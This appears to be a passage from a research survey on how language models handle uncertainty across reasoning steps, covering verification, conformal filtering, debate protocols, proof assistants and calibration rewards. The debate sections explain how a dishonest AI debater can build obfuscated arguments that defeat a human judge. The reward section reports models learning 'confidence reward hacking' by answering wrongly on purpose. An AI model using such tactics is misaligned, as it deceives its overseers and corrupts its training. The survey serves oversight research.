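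*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a second check of whether a step provides a valid basis for the next one. If a step passes the forward check but fails this one, the method splits both steps into smaller pieces, checks again, and compares the candidates for the original mistake. A mismatch between two steps doesn't show which one is wrong, so the final comparison still depends on a language model's judgment. The paper also proves that no method restricted to forward checks can always find the earliest such mismatch, but this follows almost immediately from how it defines a mismatch.

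### Deleting doubtful claims and what rests on them

Someone who wants to use a chain may prefer a shorter, reliable text over a list of scores. *Conformal prediction* uses labelled examples to set a threshold that keeps a method's error rate at or below a chosen level. In 2024 Mohri and Hashimoto used it to delete doubtful claims from a model's answer, treating each claim separately. That works for a list of facts about a person, but in an argument it can delete a step that later steps depend on. In one solution about points on a line, the filter deleted the step that calculates a slope but kept the next step, which sets "these" slopes equal.

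Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*. They call a list of claims *coherently factual* if each one can be deduced from the claims before it, the question and accepted background knowledge. A list fails this test if it includes a true claim but leaves out the basis for it.

The method first has GPT-4o map which claims depend on which. It then gives each claim a risk score based on how rarely the claim appears in five other answers to the same question.

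| Claim | Rests on | Risk | Kept at a threshold of 0.3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The question | 0.1 | Yes |
| B | A | 0.5 | No, the risk is too high |
| C | B | 0.2 | No, because B has gone |
| D | A | 0.1 | Yes |

To choose the threshold, Rubin-Toles and colleagues take problems with human-labelled solutions and find, for each one, the lowest threshold at which a mistake gets through. With 99 labelled problems and a target of 90%, they would set the threshold just below the tenth lowest of those values. A new problem's value is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the chance that a mistake gets through is at most 10%.

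In general, for a permitted error rate α and *n* labelled problems,

1 − α ≤ P(the filtered answer is coherently factual) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1)

The lower limit requires only that the new problem is *exchangeable* with the labelled ones, roughly meaning that it comes from the same source and could have been swapped with any of them. The upper limit also requires an adequate map and at least one mistake in each unfiltered answer.

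The probability is an average over problems and over the choice of labelled examples. If 80% of problems are easy and the method succeeds on 99% of those, it can fail on nearly half of the hard ones and still reach 90% overall. The guarantee doesn't apply to any particular answer, and it no longer holds if the kind of problem changes. It also depends on what the labellers consider an acceptable deduction, which differs between a schoolchild and a professional mathematician.

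A filter could meet any target by deleting every claim in enough of its outputs, so the share of claims it keeps matters as much as the guarantee. On MATH problems, the method reached 90% coherent factuality while keeping close to 80% of the claims, and 85% while keeping nearly 90%. At the 90% target, 64% of the error-free outputs contained a correct final answer, and the rest didn't include a final answer.

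Models can use the filtered text as a starting point. GPT's original answers were wrong 28% of the time. When it received the filtered text from the 90% setting and had to fill in the gaps, its error rate fell to 10.9%, compared with 16.6% when the filter had treated each claim separately.

Like many maps, this one works badly for a claim with two independent reasons, because the method deletes a claim when any claim before it in the map is missing. GPT-4o also had trouble drawing maps of longer solutions.

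### Adjusting confidence in the answer

*ChainUQ* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) changes only the confidence attached to the final answer, not the text. It first trains a small network on the model's activations to estimate whether the conclusion is right, then adjusts this estimate using several signals, including another model's judgment of whether each step has support, fits with the earlier steps and helps the conclusion.

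The adjustment lowered expected calibration error to 0.011 when Llama-3.1-8B answered questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several texts. The best standard correction, which uses only the first estimate, gave an error of 0.020. On a harder set of similar questions, that standard correction did slightly better, with an error of 0.017 against 0.020 for the adjustment.

Some of the improvement credited to the step verdicts may come from consistency between the judge's own outputs, because the pipeline uses the same judge to check the final answers and label the steps. The adjustment also combines every fault in the chain into one number, which doesn't show which step to repair.

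### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

All these methods need a judge that can recognise a bad step. Even an excellent judge fails on some arguments because one of their many steps is wrong and nobody can tell which.

Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran into such arguments while testing *debate*, a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI debaters defend opposite answers, and a person decides who wins. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the debaters can't write out their full case because an argument that is short for an AI may become infeasibly long once every step has to be simple enough for a person to judge. So in a recursive debate, one debater divides the claim into parts, the opponent picks one to challenge, and they repeat this until a person can judge what is left.

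For example, a computer can quickly show that a huge number isn't prime without finding any of its factors. If the number is the product of two large random primes, finding them is so hard that RSA encryption relies on the difficulty. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime. Any composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so the debater divides the possible factors up to the square root into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor.

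As in the lottery paradox, exactly 999 of these claims are true and one is false. The honest opponent knows this but can't identify the false claim without factoring the number. If the opponent challenges a claim at random, it will nearly always be a true one, and the dishonest debater will win.

Multiplying the ratings would not expose the trick either. If a judge rated each range separately at 0.999, all 1,000 claims would survive in about 37% of ARES runs, so the false conclusion would score about 0.37. A judge that accounted for the number having a factor, and lowered its ratings as more ranges survived, could give the conclusion a lower score.

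Barnes and Christiano concede in *Debate update* that a judge could learn to distrust this particular argument. They were more worried by what happened in debates between people about physics questions, such as one about icebergs. A dishonest debater could use a simple method to build a similar argument for every question they studied. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has an even chance of being true if it is wrong, argues that the subclaim implies their answer, and repeats. After enough rounds, the argument contains several false subclaims that sound like something an honest debater would say.

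The honest arguments were also long, and an error in any one of their many parts could have undermined them. In the printed examples, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single part to favour the honest side. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if random checks would expose a flaw, because the argument is small or would fail only if it had many flaws.

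### Betting on where the doubt lies

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes the rules of debate so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. A *prover* answers the question and divides its argument into a few subclaims. An *estimator* assigns probabilities to the subclaims, both individually and jointly. The prover then picks a subclaim to examine and bets on whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.

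The next round settles the bet. Suppose the estimator gave the chosen claim a probability of 0.3. The prover bets that this is too low and splits the claim into two parts that together are enough to establish it. If the estimator now gives a probability of 0.9 to both parts being true, its original estimate should have been 0.9, by its own figures, and the prover wins 0.6 times the round's stake on average. If the prover had bet "too high", it would have lost that amount on average. The estimator's reward is always the negative of the prover's. In the last round, human judgment replaces the estimator's new figures. The stakes rise from round to round.

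In the example of the number that isn't prime, the prover claims that neither half of the candidates contains a factor. The estimator assigns a 50% chance that any given half contains no factor, but no chance that both do. These figures are consistent with its view that the number has a factor, so the prover gains nothing from the claim. The prover can't tell whether 50% is too high or too low for either half, so its bets win nothing on average against an estimator that reports its uncertainty honestly.

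An honest prover must also be able to win, which requires an argument that doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument *ρ-stable* if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies find this is stable with ρ = 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. The claim about 1,000 ranges has ρ = 1,000, because a 0.001 chance of error about each range can make the conclusion certainly false.

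They prove two things about a debate with *d* levels of division:

- If an honest prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable, it earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average, whatever the estimator does. An estimator that starts with a lie must drop it at some point or face the human judge at the end, and the rising stakes then repay the prover for its earlier losses.
- Against any prover, some estimator can hold the average reward to that same amount multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small error. This estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover, and the proof doesn't require the prover's arguments to be stable.

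Under these conditions, a prover trained to maximise its reward against such estimators should nearly always give the right answer. The protocol rejects an unstable argument even when it is correct, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard as an error on the safe side.

That exclusion is serious for long chains of reasoning. If a conclusion needs all *q* of its subclaims, ρ equals *q*, which is Adams's bound again. With two subclaims per round and ten rounds of division, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/2¹¹, or about 0.0005. To keep a dishonest prover's reward below that, the estimator in the proof needs more computation than checking the whole argument would, so the debate saves no computation. The protocol is useful when a conclusion has many partly independent lines of support.

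Barnes raised a similar objection in the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which describes an earlier version. Barnes admired the formal work but said it doesn't solve the original examples, where the problem was to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones. Irving agreed that the result shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of how serious the problem is, and added that the two debaters need similar abilities. A stronger prover might know where a flaw lies and steer the debate away from it.

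The result is so far a theorem, and Brown-Cohen and Irving named finding a training method that works as the biggest open practical question. They also asked whether human judges can tell if pieces of evidence are independent. If judges can't, an argument may look stable even though several of its supports come from one source.

An earlier preprint defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the others, and its main theorem didn't hold. Three of the co-authors found the mistake, and the corrected version uses the probability of each subclaim on its own.

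### Proofs that a computer checks

A *proof assistant*, such as Lean, would not have accepted the faulty theorem. It is a program that reads a proof written in a formal language and checks whether each step follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms, definitions and results it has already accepted. It either accepts a step or rejects it. You et al. call a chain *hard-sound* if what comes before each claim entails it with probability 1. Formal proof meets that standard, and ARES would need only one run if its judge were a proof assistant.

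Having a program check a formal proof of every step removes most of the difficulties in this section. Doubt doesn't build up over 100,000 steps if no step is in doubt. An obfuscated argument fails because the program checks every part and rejects any that lacks a proof. The program also rejects the claim that a range contains no factor if its only support is a 99.9% likelihood. If someone withdraws a lemma, all later results that used it fail until they have new proofs.

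*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which the company had published that September. Dozens of AI agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher. To accept it, a reader only has to trust the checking program and its axioms, confirm that the proof has no gaps marked to be filled in later, and read the statement that the program accepted. The reader doesn't have to follow the agents' reasoning or assess how careful they were.

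The remaining question is whether that statement means what people think it means. Fermat's theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. If someone left out "positive", the formal statement would be false and nobody could prove it, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the conditions accidentally required *n* to be both greater than 2 and less than 2, no number would meet them, so the statement would be vacuously true and a one-line proof would pass.

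Conventions can also differ from what a reader expects. In Lean, dividing a number by zero gives zero, so a formula containing a fraction may cover cases that a mathematician would have ruled out. Many people can check the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem because it is short and uses only school arithmetic. The proof uses far more advanced ideas, but a wrong definition there can't make the final statement false if it doesn't appear in that statement. The risk is greater when a theorem's statement depends on pages of specialised definitions, because someone has to read them all and compare them with the intended ones.

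Most chains of thought are not about mathematics, and their premises remain uncertain even when written in a formal language. A proof assistant could confirm that the investigator's four steps together imply a risk to other customers, but this would not change the investigator's confidence in each step.

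## Training models to carry uncertainty forward

Carrying uncertainty forward requires an estimate of confidence in each uncertain premise, but Theron's four models put their confidence near 100% whether or not a step was right. They were ordinary instruction-following models with no special training in stating confidence. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to state its confidence more accurately, provided the reward depends on the stated confidence, which the standard reward doesn't.

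### What a lucky guess earns

Under the standard reward, an attempt earns 1 if its final answer is right and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model attempts the same problem three times. In the first attempt, it derives the answer, 12, step by step. In the second, it gets stuck at the third step, writes 12 because that looks plausible, and continues as if it had derived it. In the last, it writes that it can't get past the third step.

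The derivation and the guess both receive a reward of 1, so training strengthens both. The admission receives 0, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing has a higher expected reward whenever it has any chance of being right. The researcher Mehul Damani says in MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* that this training "gives the model no incentive to express uncertainty".

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, often after removing paragraphs needed for the answer. Accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, but the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.50).

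### Adding the Brier score

Damani and colleagues then made the reward depend on the stated confidence *q*. With *z* = 1 for a right answer and *z* = 0 for a wrong one, it is

*R* = *z* − (*q* − *z*)²

The squared term is the *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

*p* × [1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*) × *q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

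This is highest when *q* = *p*. If the answer is 60% likely to be right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.20. The highest value, *p*², also grows with *p*, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The last column averages over kinds of question that the model hadn't trained on.

| Training questions | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on other kinds |
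|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | With Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | With Brier score | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a number, but most of the gain came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues left out the analysis, calibration error on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the model trained on correctness alone to write such an analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

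### Rewards that favour wrong answers

The separate *z* in the formula is essential. Without it, a model with a 60% chance of being right would earn −0.24 on average for honestly stating 60% confidence, but could earn 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0%.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this *confidence reward hacking* and work out which rewards allow it. A reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus a weighted Brier score, is safe as long as the weight is at most 1. Replacing the Brier score with a logarithmic score is unsafe at any weight, because there is then no limit on the penalty for a correct answer stated with very low confidence. On a hard enough question, a deliberately wrong answer stated with almost 0% confidence earns more on average than an honest attempt.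 When they trained models on reading and mathematics questions, the models could learn to hack the unsafe rewards on some questions, while the safe rewards were resistant to hacking.

Safe rewards can still penalise overconfidence and underconfidence differently. One tested reward gives *q* for a right answer and *q* + ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. If the true probability is 60%, stating 80% lowers the expected reward by 0.077 and stating 40% lowers it by 0.038. With the Brier score, either error lowers it by 0.04. Models trained on such uneven rewards tended to err in the direction penalised less. A developer who worries most about guesses being treated as facts might therefore prefer a reward that penalises overconfidence more heavily.

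### Two chains with the same final confidence

Suppose two reasoning chains reach the same correct answer, each with a stated confidence of 60%. One marks its third step as a guess on which the later steps depend, while the other presents every step as fact. Both score 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, and both would have scored −0.36 if the answer had been wrong, so marking the weak step doesn't improve the model's score. The model could even produce an accurate 60% from its usual success rate on this type of problem, without identifying which step was doubtful.

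In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) came closer to rewarding doubt at each step. Their model reasoned privately, then wrote out a solution with a confidence for every claim. They multiplied these confidences or took the lowest to get a single *p*, which they used in the Brier reward for the final answer.

Multiplying the confidence levels of individual claims can hide overconfidence. If a wrong solution has ten claims at 80% each, the product is 11%, which is a sensible figure for the whole solution even though 80% is too high for the wrong claims. If the solution is instead scored by its least confident claim, the model has to give some claim 11% to get the same result.

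Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics and tested it on 100 very hard problems, with GPT-5 judging whether each claim was correct.

| Training | AUROC for claims | Calibration error for claims |
|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | 0.617 | 0.456 |
| Product of claim confidences | 0.741 | 0.311 |
| Lowest claim confidence | 0.788 | 0.258 |

These are real gains, since the reward never depended on whether any individual claim was right. But neither rule requires the model to give lower confidence to the claims that are actually uncertain. A model that gave 100% to every claim except the last, and put all its doubt there, would earn as much reward as one that gave lower confidence to the claim it had actually guessed. In the paper's sample solution, the model gives 100% to the first two claims and 95% to the last. If the AUROC pools claims from different problems, part of the improvement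 could also come from lower confidence on harder problems rather than on weaker claims.

Wu and colleagues didn't apply the method to the chain of thought itself because they found it unclear what confidence should mean there. For example, a model that correctly identifies an earlier mistake can assign high confidence to that observation but lower confidence to solving the problem.

### Process rewards and the confidence margin

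A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, so developers can use it to reward good steps as well as right answers. The scores can come from human labels, from another language model's judgments, or from letting the model continue many times from a given point and counting how often it gets the right answer (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026, *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*).

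Counting continuations is convenient because nobody has to read the steps, but it measures whether the model can still solve the problem after a given step, so a faulty step scores well if the model usually recovers from it. Wu and colleagues saw a similar effect in a network that estimates the chance of eventual success during training. Its estimate fell when the model reached a contradiction, but not at the mistake that had caused it.

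Wang, Zuo and colleagues use continuations to train confidence. They cut each chain at several points, make the model answer immediately, and record how often the answer is right. A small probe reads the model's activations at each cut and estimates that share. The reward is

*R* = *R*ₐₙₛ + λ × (*C*₊ − *C*₋)

*R*ₐₙₛ is 1 for a right final answer and −1 for a wrong one. *C*₊ is the probe's average confidence at cuts where the model is right at least half the time, and *C*₋ is its average at the other cuts. If the probe gives 70% and 90% at the better cuts and 30% and 50% at the worse ones, the margin *C*₊ − *C*₋ is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. With λ = 0.1, the margin adds 0.04 to the reward.

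The probe's calibration comes from its own training, which fits it to the measured shares. The margin alone doesn't reward calibration, because it is largest when the probe gives 100% at the better cuts and 0% at the others, even if the true shares are 60% and 40%.

Before either kind of training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had an average accuracy of 54.3% on five sets of mathematics problems and a calibration error of 0.101. Correctness-only training raised accuracy to 62.1% but also raised calibration error to 0.130. The method raised accuracy to 61.8% and lowered calibration error to 0.091. Most of its calibration advantage over correctness-only training therefore came from preventing the increase in error that such training causes.

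The next table compares calibration errors when the confidence always comes from a probe.

| Confidence reward | Olympiad problems | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.096 | 0.108 | 0.195 |
| Brier score at the end only | 0.200 | 0.224 | 0.317 |
| Brier score at every cut | 0.100 | 0.064 | 0.171 |
| Margin between cuts | 0.068 | 0.061 | 0.123 |

Rewarding confidence only at the end was worse than not rewarding it. Moving the Brier score to points inside the chain produced most of the improvement, and adding the margin lowered the error further on all three sets, though only slightly on AIME 2024.

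This is the strongest evidence here that training can make confidence accurate partway through a chain of reasoning. But the confidence is an estimate of whether the model will succeed, so it can be high despite a false step that the model will probably repair. The estimate is also available only as the probe's output, so the model can't read it when writing the next step.

### Confidence in the reasoning as a whole

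Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, have the model state two numbers, its confidence *q* in the answer and its confidence *r* in the reasoning. The reward is the Brier reward minus a penalty:

*R* = *z* − (*q* − *z*)² − λ₁ × (*q* − *r*)² if the answer is right

*R* = *z* − (*q* − *z*)² − λ₂ × *r*² if the answer is wrong

They trained three models on mathematics. Each cell gives average accuracy, then calibration error.

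| Model and test | Correctness only | Brier reward | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56.9%, 0.40 | 54.8%, 0.22 | 56.5%, 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, other questions | 47.6%, 0.50 | 46.0%, 0.20 | 47.3%, 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 66.6%, 0.32 | 66.0%, 0.16 | 66.1%, 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B, other questions | 47.2%, 0.48 | 51.0%, 0.22 | 51.6%, 0.17 |
| Llama-8B, mathematics | 59.5%, 0.35 | 52.1%, 0.29 | 56.7%, 0.25 |
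| Llama-8B, other questions | 40.5%, 0.53 | 42.1%, 0.28 | 43.3%, 0.19 |

The gains over the Brier reward are consistent, but I doubt that they come from the model assessing its reasoning, because the reward never depends on whether the reasoning was sound. In the chain that gets the year of Einstein's death right from the wrong age, the reward penalizes a model that assigns 100% confidence to the answer but low confidence to the reasoning, and doesn't penalize one that assigns 100% to both.

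The penalties also push the model to understate its confidence. If an answer is 60% likely to be right and both weights are 0.5, the expected reward is highest when the model states 54% for the answer and 32% for the reasoning. If the model is otherwise overconfident, this will reduce calibration error regardless of how accurately it assesses its steps.

Lee and Lee's own comparison supports this. On unfamiliar questions, Qwen2.5-7B had its lowest calibration error (0.15) when trained with only the penalty for wrong answers. Under that penalty alone, a model does best by always stating 0% confidence in its reasoning. However, Lee and Lee report that RL-ARC improved the calibration of the reasoning confidence more than the Brier reward did. A language model judged which reasoning was correct, and they warn that this judge makes mistakes.

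### Confidence in retrieved evidence

In *Double-Calibration* (2026), Lu, Liang and colleagues attach a confidence to a premise and give both to the model that draws the conclusion. Their premises come from a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as links between things. To answer "What is the name of Snoopy's brother?", a program can follow the "sibling" links from Snoopy to Spike and Belle, then apply the condition "male", which leaves only Spike.

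They grade such a path by how many of the candidates it finds are correct:

confidence = (0.5 + number of correct candidates) / (1 + number of candidates)

The sibling path gets 1.5/3 = 0.5, and the path with the added condition gets 1.5/2 = 0.75. The constants keep a path with a single correct candidate from getting 100%.

This calculation requires the right answer, so Lu and colleagues train a small model to predict a useful path and its confidence from the question alone. The training reward is

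*R* = λ × *F* × *m* + (1 − λ) × max(0, 1 − ξ × |*ĉ* − *c*|)

Here *m* measures how closely the proposed path matches a known good one, *F* is how well that known path finds the right answers, and *ĉ* is the stated confidence. The target *c* is the known path's confidence multiplied by *m*, and ξ sets how quickly the reward falls as the stated confidence moves away from the target.

A larger model then receives the paths and their confidences in its prompt. The table shows results for GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, on two sets of questions. The hit rate is the share of questions for which the model names a correct answer.

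| Evidence in the prompt | WebQSP hit rate | WebQSP calibration error | CWQ hit rate | CWQ calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 0.277 | 47.7% | 0.388 |
| Paths from an earlier method | 89.3% | 0.196 | 65.3% | 0.274 |
| Paths with confidences | 91.5% | 0.045 | 70.5% | 0.179 |

Someone can trace a low final confidence to a particular piece of evidence, which none of the other rewards allow. This comparison doesn't show how much the numbers contributed, because the new method's paths were also more specific than the earlier ones. It also covers only the step from retrieved evidence to an answer, and a long chain has many such steps.

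### Arguments that determine the verdict

A model's stated confidence need not follow from its written argument. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) compute the confidence from the arguments instead. One trained model writes arguments for and against a claim, and another gives each argument a base strength. The DF-QuAD formula from their earlier work then computes the claim's strength, starting from a neutral 0.5. A strength above an upper threshold means "true", one below a lower threshold means "false", and anything between means "uncertain".

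They train the model that assigns strengths to minimise

(*computed strength* − *target*)²

The target is 1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one and 0.5 for an uncertain one. Because DF-QuAD is differentiable, training can adjust each base strength according to how it contributed to the error.

The model that writes the arguments is trained with reinforcement learning. The reward is 100 points when the computed strength falls in the right range, and it decreases as the strength gets further from that range. For a true claim with an upper threshold β, the reward for a computed strength *v* below β is 200 × *v*/β − 100 points. If β were 0.7, a strength of 0.35 would give a reward of 0.

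Because the verdict depends on the arguments, the explanation can't be made up afterwards. Someone who rejects an argument can lower its strength and see exactly how the verdict changes. Starting the claim at a neutral 0.5 had made the earlier, untrained system somewhat less accurate. On two sets of claims, the trained system did better than the untrained argument-based systems and was competitive with models that give a verdict directly.

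But training on verdicts alone doesn't teach the system which arguments are good. A bad argument for a true claim helps produce the right verdict, so the system can learn to give it a high strength. The graphs also have only one level, with every argument bearing directly on the claim. An objection to an argument therefore can't weaken it, as it could in the deeper graphs of the earlier work. And a claim with equally strong arguments on both sides gets 0.5, the same as a claim with no arguments.

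### Confidence levels that models rarely state

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that a model already shows some of the time. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled confidence statements from three models before this kind of training. Fewer than 5% of the statements expressed confidence below 50%, and the models stated high confidence even in wrong answers.

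They prove that training pushes a model towards or away from a confidence number in proportion to how often the model states it. If a model states "30%" once in a thousand attempts, even a large reward for doing so will hardly change its behaviour. When they trained Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward, calibration error fell but AUROC did not improve. The model had mostly shifted between a few numbers it used often until their average was about right. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

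To address this, they fine-tune the model on a wider range of confidence levels before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target halfway between the success rate on that question and its own score, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the right answers get 80% and the wrong ones 30%, so the average target is still 60%. They use the same number of examples for each target and train the model to reproduce the reasoning only from correct answers. Starting from the fine-tuned model improved both calibration and AUROC for five reinforcement learning methods across 16 sets of problems.

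### Weak transfer to new subjects

Calibration learned on one subject carries over only partly to others. Damani and colleagues' models still had calibration errors of 0.21 and 0.25 on unfamiliar kinds of questions. When Wang, Zuo and colleagues trained a different model on mathematics with the same reward, its calibration error on graduate-level science questions was 0.562.

Wu and colleagues describe calibration as a skill that transfers independently of knowledge. Their best evidence is that training on mathematics, with one confidence score for the whole answer, raised AUROC from 0.561 to 0.704 on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. But the trained model answered only 5.8% of these questions correctly and had a calibration error of 0.459, which implies an average confidence of roughly 50%. The ability to rank answers by confidence therefore transferred much better than the ability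 to set the right level of confidence.

### Whether doubt passes from one step to the next

Nobody appears to have tested whether this kind of training makes a model that is less confident in one step also less confident in the steps that depend on it. Wu and colleagues compared a model's confidence in each claim with whether that claim was correct, and Wang, Zuo and colleagues compared confidence partway through with whether the model eventually succeeded. A model could do well on both comparisons without adjusting its confidence in one step to reflect its confidence in another. Park and colleagues fine-tuned on examples with withdrawn premises, but they trained final answers, not confidence.

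Training on single steps would also require deciding how to judge a step that relies on an earlier mistake. *Confidence-Aware Alignment Makes Reasoning LLMs More Reliable* (2026) describes a method in which an evaluator checks each step, and training aligns the model's confidence with the evaluator's verdicts. If the evaluator marks a step as wrong because of an earlier mistake, training pushes the model to lower its confidence in that step too. If the evaluator marks the same step as a valid inference, the model learns to be confident in it, and some other mechanism has to carry the earlier doubt forward.

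Reasoning text could carry uncertainty forward if models wrote accurate hedges. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to match their wording to how consistently they gave the same answer. For instance, a model that contradicted an answer in about 40% of samples learned to call it "likely". A 13-billion-parameter model's score for this match rose from 0.52 to 0.78, where 0.5 means wording and consistency are unrelated and 1 means they match perfectly. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. But at least 98% of the training answers made a single claim, so the models had no practice in reasoning from a premise they had just called likely.

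*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* comes closest to directly testing whether training helps models carry uncertainty forward, and its results give little encouragement. One of its two small models was trained specifically for calibration. When the models hesitated during their reasoning, this model's confidence moved more, staying within 2 percentage points 49.0% of the time, compared with 78.5% for the other model. But neither model's confidence consistently fell after hesitation.
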